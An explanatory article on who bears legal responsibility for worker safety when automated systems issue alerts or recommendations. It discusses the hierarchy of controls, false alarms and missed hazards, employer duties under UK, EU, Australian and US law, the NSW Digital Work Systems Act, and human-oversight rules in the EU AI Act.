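# Human responsibility for worker safety when automated systems issue alerts and recommendations

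## What automated safety systems do and what employers owe their workers

Automated safety systems are devices and programs that monitor a workplace or the people in it for signs of danger. The oldest, such as smoke detectors and gas alarms, measure one thing and sound when the reading passes a set level. Employers have since added cameras with image-recognition software, radio tags that track people and vehicles, sensors in helmets and boots, and software that estimates where the next accident is likely to happen. Some of these systems only warn, some recommend actions, and some stop a machine on their own. People still choose which systems to buy, where to put them, how sensitive to make them, and what should happen when they go off. So when a worker gets hurt in a workplace that uses these systems, it is often unclear at first who should have done what.

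### Kinds of system

The systems differ mainly in what they sense and what they put out.

| Kind | What it senses or takes in | What it usually puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Gas and process alarms | Gas concentration, temperature, pressure, the level in a tank | A siren, light or control-room message when a reading crosses a limit |
| Vehicle proximity warnings | Distance between a vehicle and a person, by radio tag, ultrasound or camera | Sound, light or vibration for the driver or the pedestrian; on some vehicles, slowing or stopping |
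| Driver-fatigue cameras | The driver's eyelids, gaze and head position | A sound or vibration in the cab, often with a message to a supervisor |
| Cameras that check protective equipment | Whether a helmet, vest, gloves or glasses appear in the picture | An alarm, a record for managers, or a door that stays shut |
| Wearables | The wearer's movement, posture, location or pulse, or the gas, noise and vibration around them | A buzz for the wearer, a message to a supervisor |
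| Predictive risk scores | Records of past incidents, near misses, inspections and maintenance | A ranking of sites, tasks or machines by expected risk |
| Generative AI | Whatever text a user types in or uploads | A draft risk assessment or procedure |

*Safety controls for the use of mobile plant, vehicles, and machinery* (Wijekulasuriya, 2026), a review for the workplace safety regulator in New South Wales, describes how the camera systems usually work. Cameras around a site send images to a central computer, where software trained on many example images picks out people, vehicles or helmets. The installer marks a dangerous area on the image with a "virtual fence", and the software checks whether anyone crosses it. Tag systems instead use one unit on the forklift and another on the worker, and an alert goes off when the two come within a preset distance. In one Bluetooth version, the driver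 is alerted by orange or red lights and a vibrating seatbelt.

Wearables are the most varied group. Hess, Skoczylas and colleagues (2024), in *Smart digital systems for improving worker safety and health*, compared nine case studies for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA). These included a device that tells workers how much vibration their tools expose them to and a headband that checks the wearer's brainwaves for fatigue, whereas a camera would check the eyes and head. EU-OSHA's *Smart digital systems for better safety and health at work* also describes insoles that detect falls and let the wearer call for help by tapping the right foot against the left three times.

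Risk scores and generative AI work from an employer's records rather than from sensors of their own, so their output can be no better than those records. If a foreman notes a near miss on paper and leaves it in a drawer, for example, it will not raise anyone's risk score.

### How widely employers use them

*The Safety Shift* (Wolters Kluwer and National Safety Council, 2026) reports on a February and March 2026 online survey of 1,053 people in the United States with senior or managerial responsibility for safety. Of these, 20% reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% reported moderate or limited use, 16% were exploring or piloting it, and 2% reported no use.

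The two organisations commissioned the survey together and do not say how they split the cost. The National Safety Council is a non-profit that campaigns for safety. Wolters Kluwer is a software and information company whose Enablon business sells safety-management software. Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced the survey's findings together with an Enablon product for coordinating AI agents. Because the company sells such software, it gains from the news that nearly everyone already uses AI.

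The numbers are still useful, but "moderate or limited use" is broad enough to include a manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up an incident report. EHS Today's *EHS, ESG Professionals Laying Foundation for AI Deployment* covers an earlier conference poll by the same company with a more demanding question, in which 3% of respondents were scaling AI across several processes and 2% had it embedded with measurable results. Office work probably accounts for much of the gap. Cority's *The State of AI In EHS & Sustainability* (2026), which a safety-software vendor sponsored, reports AI use at 94% of the 109 companies in its sample, covering research, content creation, data analysis and decision support.

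In EU-OSHA's *OSH Pulse* (2025), a survey of more than 25,000 workers across the EU, only 18% said that digital technology monitors noise, chemicals, dust or gases around them, and only 7% said that it monitors things like their heart rate or posture.

The most common worry in the American survey, shared by 51% of respondents, was overreliance on AI in place of human judgment. (The National Safety Council's press release for the survey, *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026), gives 65%, but in the full report that is the highest figure, among organisations less ready for AI.) The survey also found that 44% plan to rely on automation or AI to help make up for retiring safety staff, who would otherwise be doing the checking.

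### Alerts, recommendations and automatic actions

An alert is a message that a hazard may be present, and it does nothing unless someone responds. A recommendation is advice on what to do, such as a ranking of sites to inspect, a proposed guard for a machine or a drafted procedure. An automatic action is a step the system takes without waiting for a person.

MSHA, the US mine-safety agency, helped develop proximity detection for mining machinery after a series of deaths. Between 1984 and August 2008, 30 fatal crushing or pinning accidents involved remote-controlled continuous miners, the machines that cut coal from the face. Engineers can program the detectors to send a warning, shut the machine down, or both, so someone chooses whether the machine stops automatically or relies on a person to respond to the warning.

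Collision-avoidance systems still usually rely on alerts, and most of those in Wijekulasuriya's review depend on the operator to act when a light or buzzer comes on. Some systems for fixed and farm machinery act without the operator. Researchers gave the operator of an olive-net collecting machine a wristband with a radio tag and put an antenna next to the dangerous moving part. In every prototype test, the machine stopped before the operator's body reached that part. A factory in Thailand put a camera at the door to its plant floor, and the door opened only when software recognised a vest, gloves and glasses on the person outside.

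Recommendations are harder to keep separate from decisions. A manager is supposed to read the software's draft risk assessment, compare it with the actual job and correct it. If the manager signs it unread, the draft becomes the procedure, and the recommendation is in practice an automated decision.

### False alarms and missed hazards

An automated safety system can give a false alarm when there is no real danger, or miss a real hazard and give no alert. For any given system, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. The software in a typical camera system scores each picture for how likely it is that a person is in the danger zone, and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer people but gives more false alarms. Better cameras or software can reduce both kinds of error, but someone still has to choose the threshold,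 and that is a safety decision even if an engineer at the supplier made it long before the system was in use.

One system in Wijekulasuriya's review, on a Chinese worksite with high-voltage equipment, shows how much judgment goes into deciding when an alarm should sound. Its designers set the alarm to sound only when a worker had completely entered the danger zone, and they wrote rules to recognise "short-term non-threatening" behaviour, such as lingering near the boundary. In simple daytime scenes the system was 95% accurate at detecting entries and responded in 150 milliseconds on average, but it gave more false alarms at night and in rain. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors are false alarms and how many are missed hazards, which is what a worker near the equipment would most want to know.

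Test results tend to overstate how well these systems work. Andriescu, Battaglini and colleagues (2022), in *Smart digital monitoring systems for occupational safety and health*, point out that certifiers assess sensors in laboratory-like conditions, while real sites have dust, heat, fire and a lot of steel. Range and speed also limit these systems. One ultrasonic sensor for forklift blind spots reached only a metre from the truck, according to Wijekulasuriya, which may be less than the truck needs to stop. A tracking system in an Italian warehouse located forklifts accurately only when they moved at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace.

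People notice a false alarm at once and complain about it, but a missed hazard usually leaves no trace unless someone gets hurt or reviews the footage. After running a system for a year, an employer can therefore have a fair idea of how often it gives false alarms but very little idea of what it misses.

### The employer's duty and the hierarchy of controls

Employers must find out what could injure their workers and take measures to prevent it. In the EU, according to Andriescu and colleagues' summary of the 1989 framework directive on safety at work, this includes assessing risks, taking preventive and protective measures and keeping a list of accidents. The duty concerns the danger itself, so an employer whose new system detects a danger still has to deal with it.

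The hierarchy of controls ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, lists five levels, generally from most to least effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. The University of Texas at Austin's *Hierarchy of Controls Worksheet* applies them to forklifts and pedestrians. An employer could eliminate the forklifts by moving goods on conveyors, or substitute hand trucks for them. Engineering controls would separate forklifts from people with barriers and separate aisles. Administrative controls change how people work or what they know, and the worksheet includes warning lights and backup alarms in this category. High-visibility vests are personal protective equipment, the last level.

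Alerts are on the fourth of five levels in the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures from most to least effective. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, classifies backup alarms, smoke detectors and computer messages as warnings, a type of administrative control. It classifies machine guards and interlocks (devices that keep a machine from running while its guard is open) as engineering controls. Alerts rank low because they don't separate people from the hazard, such as a truck in the same aisle. For an alert to prevent an injury, somebody has to notice it, understand it, believe it, and have the time and room to act, whereas a barrier works even when nobody is paying attention.

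Authorities sometimes classify the same device differently. The Texas worksheet lists motion-detector alarms at blind corners as engineering controls, presumably because they are equipment mounted on a wall. OSHA's approach seems sounder, because the protection still depends on a person reacting. By the same reasoning, a sensor that stops the truck belongs with the interlocks. An AI camera that sounds a buzzer ranks with other alarms, however sophisticated its software, but connecting it to the brakes would move it up the hierarchy.

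Alerts are still a sensible way to deal with residual risk, the danger that remains once barriers are in place. OSHA advises employers to combine levels of control, since even a good ventilation system needs training and inspections to keep it working, and it accepts that the higher levels are not always feasible. The problem arises when employers install alerts instead of barriers. Andriescu and colleagues warn that employers may come to rely on monitoring systems at the expense of other measures, and may feel that they have met their obligations when the change is only cosmetic. This warning is an informed concern based on interviews with unions, employers' representatives and researchers, and it does not establish how often this happens.

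### Four meanings of responsibility

People use "responsible" to mean at least four things, and they often switch between them when arguing about automated systems. Suppose a gas alarm sounds at night in a chemical plant. The operator in the control room has the task of responding. The company that runs the plant has a legal duty to protect its workers from the gas. If a worker dies, there is also liability, since a court may order the company to pay damages or a fine and, in some countries, may convict a manager. Somebody, perhaps the plant's director, will also be accountable, meaning they will have to explain to inspectors and the family what happened and why.

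These can fall on different people. An insurer may pay for an accident without having had a task at the plant. A director may have to explain an alarm setting that a predecessor approved. Most employers buy their systems, so a second company is usually involved. Hess and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, the provider is the business that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the business that uses it.

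An employer can use a camera to monitor an aisle, but the camera cannot owe anyone a duty, pay a fine or answer questions at an inquest. People disagree about whether handing over the task should change who bears those responsibilities.

Distinguishing the meanings of responsibility also makes some familiar complaints more precise. When Andriescu and colleagues write that monitoring systems may "blur" responsibility for safety, they mostly describe tasks that nobody does, such as completing risk assessments or taking corrective measures in response to data. The legal duty may still be clear. Wijekulasuriya raises a problem of accountability, that some AI systems work as a "black box" whose reasoning the employer cannot follow. A manager may then be required to explain a decision but be unable to.

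### An illustrative warehouse

In a hypothetical warehouse with illustrative figures, forklifts and pedestrians share the aisles, and cameras monitor the places where they meet. Each eight-hour shift has 10,000 monitored encounters between a forklift and a pedestrian, of which 10 are dangerous. The system detects 95% of the dangerous encounters and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Each flag triggers an alert, but the forklift keeps moving unless the driver brakes. The example assumes that both rates hold throughout the shift and in any light, which is optimistic given the Chinese system's performance at night and in rain.

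## The view that existing law already keeps the duty with the employer

Suppose a forklift in that warehouse hits a pedestrian after the cameras miss the person, or after they detect the person but the driver keeps going. Many lawyers, regulators and safety professionals think neither case calls for a new legal principle. The employer owed the pedestrian a duty before it installed the cameras, which are one way it chose to meet that duty, and it still owes the duty if they fail. A court would ask whether the employer did enough to protect people sharing an aisle with forklifts, just as it would if the employer had relied on a mirror or a person with a whistle.

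There are good practical reasons for this view. The employer lays out the aisles, sets the drivers' targets, picks the warning system and decides how sensitive to make it, so it is usually best able to reduce the danger. If buying a system moved some of the duty elsewhere, an employer could reduce its liability by buying a mediocre one. Laws that single out a technology also go out of date and lead to disputes over whether older devices, such as float-switch alarms, count as that technology.

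### The duty in the statutes

Long before safety software existed, British judges decided that employers remain responsible for safety when they delegate the work. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1937), haulage machinery crushed a miner who was leaving the pit at the end of his shift. The company argued that it had handed the technical management of the mine to a qualified manager, as the law required. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this defence. It held that an employer could delegate the job of arranging a safe system of work but remained answerable if the person it chose did the job badly.

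Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty. The name is slightly misleading, because the employer may delegate as much of the work as it likes but keeps the responsibility. If the employer still has the duty after handing the work to a qualified manager, it is hard to see why handing the work to software would end it.

In the EU, Article 5 of Framework Directive 89/391/EEC requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Employers keep this responsibility even when they bring in outside safety services, and workers' own safety obligations do not reduce it. Member states may make an exception for events that the employer could not have foreseen or could not have avoided even with all due care. A camera's poor performance in the dark would probably not qualify, because this weakness is well known.

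NFP Ireland's *AI in workplace safety* applies the same reasoning to Ireland's 2005 safety act and says that an AI-generated risk assessment cannot inspect a workplace, consult employees or accept legal responsibility on the employer's behalf. NFP is a consultancy that sells this kind of help, but its reading of the law is conventional.

Section 2 of the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable", which includes providing and maintaining safe equipment and safe systems of work. Section 3 extends a similar duty to people the employer does not employ, such as contractors and visitors. Under section 40, once prosecutors have shown that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer therefore cannot meet this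 burden just by showing that it bought expensive cameras.

Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which most states and territories have adopted, is the most direct. Under section 14, nobody can transfer a duty to another person. Section 19 places the main duty on "a person conducting a business or undertaking", a wider term than "employer" that also covers a firm directing contractors. Several businesses can owe the same duty, and each must meet it as far as it can influence and control the matter. Safe Work Australia, the national body that develops the model laws, applies these general duties to AI. A business must identify how the technology it uses might affect health and safety, and control the risks as far as it reasonably can. Designers also have duties, but these do not replace the employer's.

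In the United States, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act 1970 requires each employer to provide a workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This is narrower than the British and Australian duties, since it covers only serious hazards that the employer or its industry recognises. OSHA must also show that there was a feasible way to reduce the hazard. But the clause makes no distinction between hazards monitored by a supervisor and those monitored by a sensor.

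The burden of proof also differs. A British employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas in Australia the prosecution has to prove that the employer could have. Two employers with the same failed camera might therefore fare differently in court, even though both owed the duty.

### What "reasonably practicable" asks of an employer

The classic account of "reasonably practicable" comes from another British mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Under its test, an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The European Commission later took the UK to the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that the phrase weakened the duty in the Framework Directive, but it lost in 2007.

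An employer considering a warning system has to compare it with other precautions as well as with doing nothing. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a serious forklift accident would do £3 million of harm and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The expected harm is £30,000 a year. Cameras with a buzzer cost £5,000 a year and prevent 40% of the harm. Barriers cost £25,000 a year and prevent 90% of whatever harm would otherwise remain.

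If the employer considers the barriers first, they prevent £27,000 of expected harm for £25,000, so they are worth having on an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. If it installs the cameras first, only £18,000 of expected harm remains. The barriers would then prevent £16,200 of harm for the same £25,000, and might well fail that comparison. The legal test is stricter, requiring the barriers unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law fixes no ratio, but a cost of about one and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the employer probably still has to install the barriers.

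The example shows how a cheap warning system can make a better control look like poor value. Safe Work Australia tells businesses to eliminate risks where that is reasonably practicable and to minimise them only where it is not. This is a reason to consider the barriers before the warning system.

HSF Kramer's *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations*, a law firm's briefing from July 2026, says the duty may require an employer to buy an AI system in some settings. What is reasonably practicable depends partly on which precautions are available and suitable, so the standard rises as a technology becomes established. The firm cites a safety alert that Queensland's mining safety regulator issued after a serious accident with a shuttle car, a vehicle that hauls coal underground. The regulator called on the senior executives of mine sites to evaluate additional engineering controls, particularly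 AI or infrared cameras.

The reasoning is sound, although a duty to evaluate a system doesn't oblige an employer to install it, and law firms have an interest in telling clients that their obligations are growing. The reasoning also means that the general duty can push employers towards new technology without any new statute.

Once an employer owns the system, cost will seldom excuse a failure to use it properly, because the equipment is already paid for and the remaining steps, such as cleaning a lens, answering an alert or reading the log each week, are often cheap. The system also adds to what the employer knows or ought to know about the danger, which is expressly part of the Australian legal test of what was reasonably practicable. An employer that switches the system off because the noise annoys people will have trouble arguing later that no such precaution was available.

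Safe Work Australia says in its guidance that a business must modify or replace a control that isn't working, and must review its controls before a change, such as a software update, that is likely to bring risks they may not cover. The agency suggests human oversight and audits to check that the technology works as planned, and warns against relying on technology to assess fatigue without proper human interpretation.

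In the illustrative warehouse, the cameras miss an average of one dangerous encounter every two shifts. An employer that knows this figure can't treat a silent buzzer as proof that the aisle is clear.

### What directors and senior managers must do

A company depends on people to read its alarm logs, so some legal systems place duties on the people who run it as well as on the company itself. Section 27 of Australia's model act requires a company's officers to exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its duties. Officers are directors and others who take part in decisions affecting the whole business or a substantial part of it.

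Due diligence requires officers to take reasonable steps to keep up with safety matters, understand the hazards of the business, and make sure the business has and uses suitable resources and processes. These must include a process for receiving and considering information about incidents, hazards and risks, and responding to it in a timely way. Officers must also verify that people use these processes.

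This comes close to a rule about alerts. A director of the warehouse company doesn't have to watch the cameras, but should be able to find out how many alerts went unanswered last month and what anyone did about them. A court can convict an officer of breaching this duty even if the company has not been convicted. In Britain, by contrast, a director commits an offence under section 37 of the 1974 Act if the company commits an offence with the director's consent or connivance, or through the director's neglect.

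HSF Kramer notes that an officer has to verify that a fatigue monitor or hazard detector works as intended but may be unable to audit it by traditional methods, and that it is unclear how far the officer can rely on the supplier's expertise. Section 27 does not resolve this difficulty. A defender of the existing law could fairly answer that directors routinely rely on experts, for pressure vessels as well as software. They can also test a detector without understanding its code, for instance by having someone walk a dummy through the danger zone at night and counting the alerts.

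### The New South Wales Act

New South Wales decided to legislate anyway. Its parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill on 12 February 2026, and *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems* (McDonald, 2026) describes the state as the first in Australia to regulate such systems in its safety law. The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also included "software", but according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, parliament dropped it to try to address fears that the definition would cover email. The definition is still very broad. A gas detector that starts a ventilation fan is presumably automation, and a program that ranks sites by risk uses an algorithm.

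The Act adds two duties to the state's version of the model law:

- New section 19(3)(c1) makes the main duty include ensuring, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the business's use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk.
- New section 21A applies the same standard to the allocation of work by these systems. A business must consider whether this leads to excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or to unlawful discrimination.

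Section 21A mainly covers software that allocates shifts and delivery rounds, so it will rarely matter when a safety alert goes wrong. Section 19(3)(c1) is more relevant but still fits some cases awkwardly. If a camera fails to detect a pedestrian near a forklift, the danger comes from the forklift, and someone could argue that using the camera did not put the pedestrian at risk. That argument is weaker if the employer removed a barrier or a spotter because it trusted the camera. The older general duty applies in either case because it also covers the forklift.

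Sophie Cotsis, the state's work health and safety minister, told parliament the bill clarifies that "managers are responsible for the human impact" if businesses delegate tasks to an algorithm that causes harm. Her statement explains the policy clearly enough but is imprecise about the law, because the new duties fall on the business. Senior managers who count as officers have a duty of due diligence, while a shift manager who is not an officer will generally have only a worker's duty to take reasonable care.

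Most of the Act was not yet in force in mid-2026. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state's safety regulator, the Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for developing a set of guidelines have commenced. The guidelines cover a new power that will let union officials with safety entry permits require reasonable help to inspect a digital work system when they suspect a breach. The remaining provisions, including sections 19(3)(c1) and 21A, will start on a date proclaimed by the government, at least a month after the regulator publishes the guidelines.

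Lander & Rogers' *NSW's new digital work systems laws* reported in mid-2026 that consultation on the guidelines was under way, and in late July HSF Kramer still described the changes as "impending". A proclamation could have brought the new sections into force since then, so NSW employers should check the official legislation register before relying on them.

Critics object that the new duty duplicates the old one. Mallesons reports that many commentators think section 19 was already broad enough to cover AI. In the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Calls for NSW Government to rethink new digital safety laws for workplaces* (2026), the institute's chair, Celia Antonovsky, argues that a driver who is tired because of an unachievable target faces the same risk whether a manager or an algorithm set it. On this view, the real hazard is badly designed work, and a law that treats technology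 as a unique hazard distracts from it. The institute represents safety professionals. The employers' complaint about red tape appears in Business NSW's *Heavy-handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026), which objects mostly to giving unions access to company systems.

The government replied that the law should leave no room for argument. The state's treasurer told parliament that the bill would "put beyond doubt" that safety law covers digital systems. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* likewise calls the change to the main duty a clarification, and uses the word "new" only for the duty about allocating work and for the inspection power. The inspection power is only partly new, since permit holders could already inspect a digital system and will gain a right to assistance in doing so.

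Both sides therefore agree that the employer already owed the duty, but they disagree about whether it is worth stating explicitly. Doing so could help because a manager who has never read section 19 might sincerely believe that the vendor is responsible, but it also adds another definition to argue over. The clarification may not last, because the state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election, and the minister must review them if the national model laws come to deal with the same matters.

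A review of those model laws came out in October 2026. The Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) reports that the review calls for a national strategy on AI and other new technologies to address surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control. These concerns are close to those of section 21A and do not include missed or ignored safety alerts.

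### The British regulator's position

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has so far taken the existing-law view. It regulates the use of AI where this affects health and safety in the workplaces it covers, and it relies mainly on the 1974 Act, which sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. HSE Network, a trade site, summarises the regulator's January 2026 statement in *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as placing AI within existing law rather than in an exceptional category. The law firm Foot Anstey reads it the same way in *What role does AI have in the future of health and safety?*, saying that the Act's requirements apply whatever technology an employer uses.

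HSE also places the main responsibility for managing a risk on the "dutyholder", the person or organisation that creates it. In the warehouse, this is the business running the forklifts. It had already created the danger by putting trucks and people in the same aisles before the camera was installed.

The regulator, HSE, has reviewed machinery safety standards with robotics and AI in mind and has examined how AI could affect safety at sites with major accident hazards. It plans further work on regulation, guidance and standards in 2026/27. This work is consistent with the view that existing law already keeps the duty with the employer, but it suggests that employers do not yet have all the instructions they need.

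### How far the duty settles the matter

The existing-law view is convincing about who owes the duty, but it is much less helpful to a supervisor deciding what should happen when an alarm sounds. One warehouse might require drivers to stop at every alert, while another lets them use their judgment and has a supervisor review the footage every Friday. Both employers owe the same duty, and an inspector could step in at either site before anyone got hurt. But the wording of the general duty doesn't specify which arrangement is good enough, how quickly someone must respond, or how many false alarms are too many.

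Defenders of the view would reply that this is deliberate. A refinery and a bakery need different rules for their alarms, and a single statute would be a poor place to set out both. Codes of practice can add detail where employers need it. Cueto (2026), in *Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses*, describes how this works with the New South Wales code on psychosocial hazards such as bullying and excessive work demands. Since 1 July 2026, employers in the state have had to follow the code or show that their own approach is at least as protective. A code on safety alerts could work the same way without changing who owes the duty. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a new principle, but defenders who make it concede that someone still has to write the rules.

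The general duty is vaguest about people in the middle of an organisation. Directors must exercise due diligence and workers must take reasonable care, but a typical alert system also depends on a supervisor who receives the messages, a safety adviser who chose the settings and an IT technician who installs the updates. The duty does not divide the work among these three, so each can honestly believe that one of the others is reading the log.

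Public opinion doesn't divide the responsibility either. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that when unreviewed AI-generated safety documents cause an injury, workers blame leaders and safety teams rather than employees. That is reasonable, but it groups directors, who have a legal duty to check, with safety advisers, who may have had no authority to stop anything.

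Sites with several businesses have the same problem on a larger scale. A warehouse owner, a labour-hire agency and a haulage firm may all owe a duty to the same pedestrian, and none of them can pass it to the others. This protects the pedestrian's legal position but doesn't ensure that anyone is watching the screen, so Australian law also requires businesses with overlapping duties to consult one another and coordinate their work.

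HSF Kramer reports that Safe Work Australia has identified a need for clearer definitions of roles and responsibilities, particularly where AI may contribute to a safety breach without anyone intending it. The general duty obliges the employer to define those roles by naming the person who must respond to each kind of alert and giving that person the time and authority to do so. An employer that never does this may well be in breach, but often no one will establish that until after an injury.

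## The view that a person must be able to check and override the system

The general duty lets an employer decide who must respond to an alert and what that person may do about it. Supporters of a specific rule on human oversight think this gives employers too much discretion. They think at least one identifiable person should be able to understand, check, override and stop any automated system a workplace relies on, and that the law should require this before anyone gets hurt.

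The best argument for such a rule is that an employer can appoint an overseer, but usually only the company that built the system can add a stop button to a sealed product or make the software show why it flagged one aisle and ignored the next. A rule that binds only the employer may therefore leave the overseer without the means to oversee the system.

A supplier trains its software mostly on pictures from other sites, while the shift supervisor knows that someone moved the racking on Tuesday and that low sun blinds one camera every afternoon. If the supervisor cannot act on this local knowledge, the employer has lost a safeguard it had before buying the system. A specific rule would also make inspections easier, since an inspector could ask to meet the overseer and then ask them to stop the system.

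### Human in command

EU-OSHA calls its version of this idea "human in command", meaning that technology should support people's decisions without replacing them, and that workers should have a say in how their employer introduces it. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the EU's expert group on AI distinguished this phrase from two similar ones. A human *in the loop* can step in at every decision. A human *on the loop* monitors the system as it runs and intervenes when something looks wrong. A human *in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether, when and how to use it.

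In the warehouse example, the driver who hears the buzzer and brakes is in the loop, and a supervisor who follows the alerts during the shift is on the loop. The manager who decides whether the cameras justify taking down a barrier is in command, and that decision probably affects pedestrians' safety more than any single alert.

The expert group accepted that having a person step in at every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. A machine that has to stop within a fraction of a second can't wait for anyone's approval. A person can still be in command of automatic action if they chose it, know its limits and can withdraw it. But this principle is easy to meet formally without any continuing oversight. A board that approved the cameras three years ago and hasn't thought about them since could still claim to be in command.

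### What makes human control meaningful

Philosophers have tried to work out what else control requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but doesn't control much. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions a system must meet. They adapted them from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when those actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

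The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The reason to stop a forklift is that somebody is in its path. If the software detects people in bright vests but not people in dark coats, it is responding to the vest instead of the person, and so fails the condition. Changing a setting can also break the condition. Suppose a manager makes the cameras less sensitive because the alerts are slowing down the loading bay. The system then responds partly to the manager's interest in speed and less to worker safety, which is the reason for having it.

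The second condition is *tracing*. The system's actions must be traceable to at least one of its designers or users who can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and who can also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A safety adviser who set the cameras' sensitivity would qualify if they knew that the system misses one dangerous encounter in 20 and that they would have to explain the setting after an accident. A temporary worker told only to keep an eye on the screen would not qualify.

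This account supports the oversight view only in part. An automatic brake that nobody can override in the moment could meet both conditions, if it reliably stops for people and a competent engineer is responsible for it. A supervisor who has an override button but doesn't understand how the system works could fail the second. The account therefore gives good reason to require understanding and clear roles, but less reason to require an override button.

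It also leaves two practical problems unresolved. The driver, the pedestrian and the manager have different reasons for wanting the system to behave in certain ways, and somebody has to decide which reasons count. Tracing requires only one person, who might be an engineer in another country and of little help to a pedestrian in the aisle. An inspector couldn't enforce the two conditions as they stand, so legislators needed something more concrete.

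### What Article 14 requires of the system

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closest to turning this view into law. Article 14, which applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, requires providers to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

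The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
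- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities suit recommendations better than alerts. A manager who reads an AI-drafted risk assessment needs to interpret it, doubt it and be free to reject it. The power to override adds little to an alert, because a driver can already ignore a buzzer, and it is no help when the system misses a hazard and gives no alert. The first ability on the list helps most with missed hazards, because an overseer who knows that the cameras do badly in rain can put a spotter in the aisle on wet days.

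Automatic actions raise the opposite problem, because a rule that let every operator override a protective stop would make many machines more dangerous. Safety engineers try to make interlocks hard to defeat because hurried operators will often want to defeat them. The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow the override to be restricted, for instance to a maintenance supervisor who has first checked that the area is clear.

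On automation bias, the article requires only that the provider enable overseers to remain aware of it, and awareness may not be enough to make them catch errors. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no such requirement for a system that reports that an aisle is empty.

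### What Article 26 requires of the employer

Article 26 covers the deployer, which in a workplace is usually the employer. The employer must use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

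The employer must also monitor how the system works. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, such as a death, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. An injury claim can take years to reach court, so an employer would be wise to keep the logs of any accident for much longer.

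Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Pape (2026) reduces the employer's role to this duty and human oversight. This understates the importance of the duties to monitor the system and suspend its use, which could do more to prevent an accident than informing workers. But Pape is right that the AI Act places fewer obligations on deployers than on providers.

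The most useful requirement in Article 26 may be that overseers have "authority". An employer that left a junior employee watching a screen with no permission to stop anything would be in breach for that reason alone. The article doesn't specify how many screens one person may watch or for how long, although an overseer with 40 screens arguably lacks the "necessary support".

### When the rules begin to apply

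Neither article binds employers yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Annex III rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

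The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it allowed the Commission to limit many of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products where other EU law gives equal or better protection.

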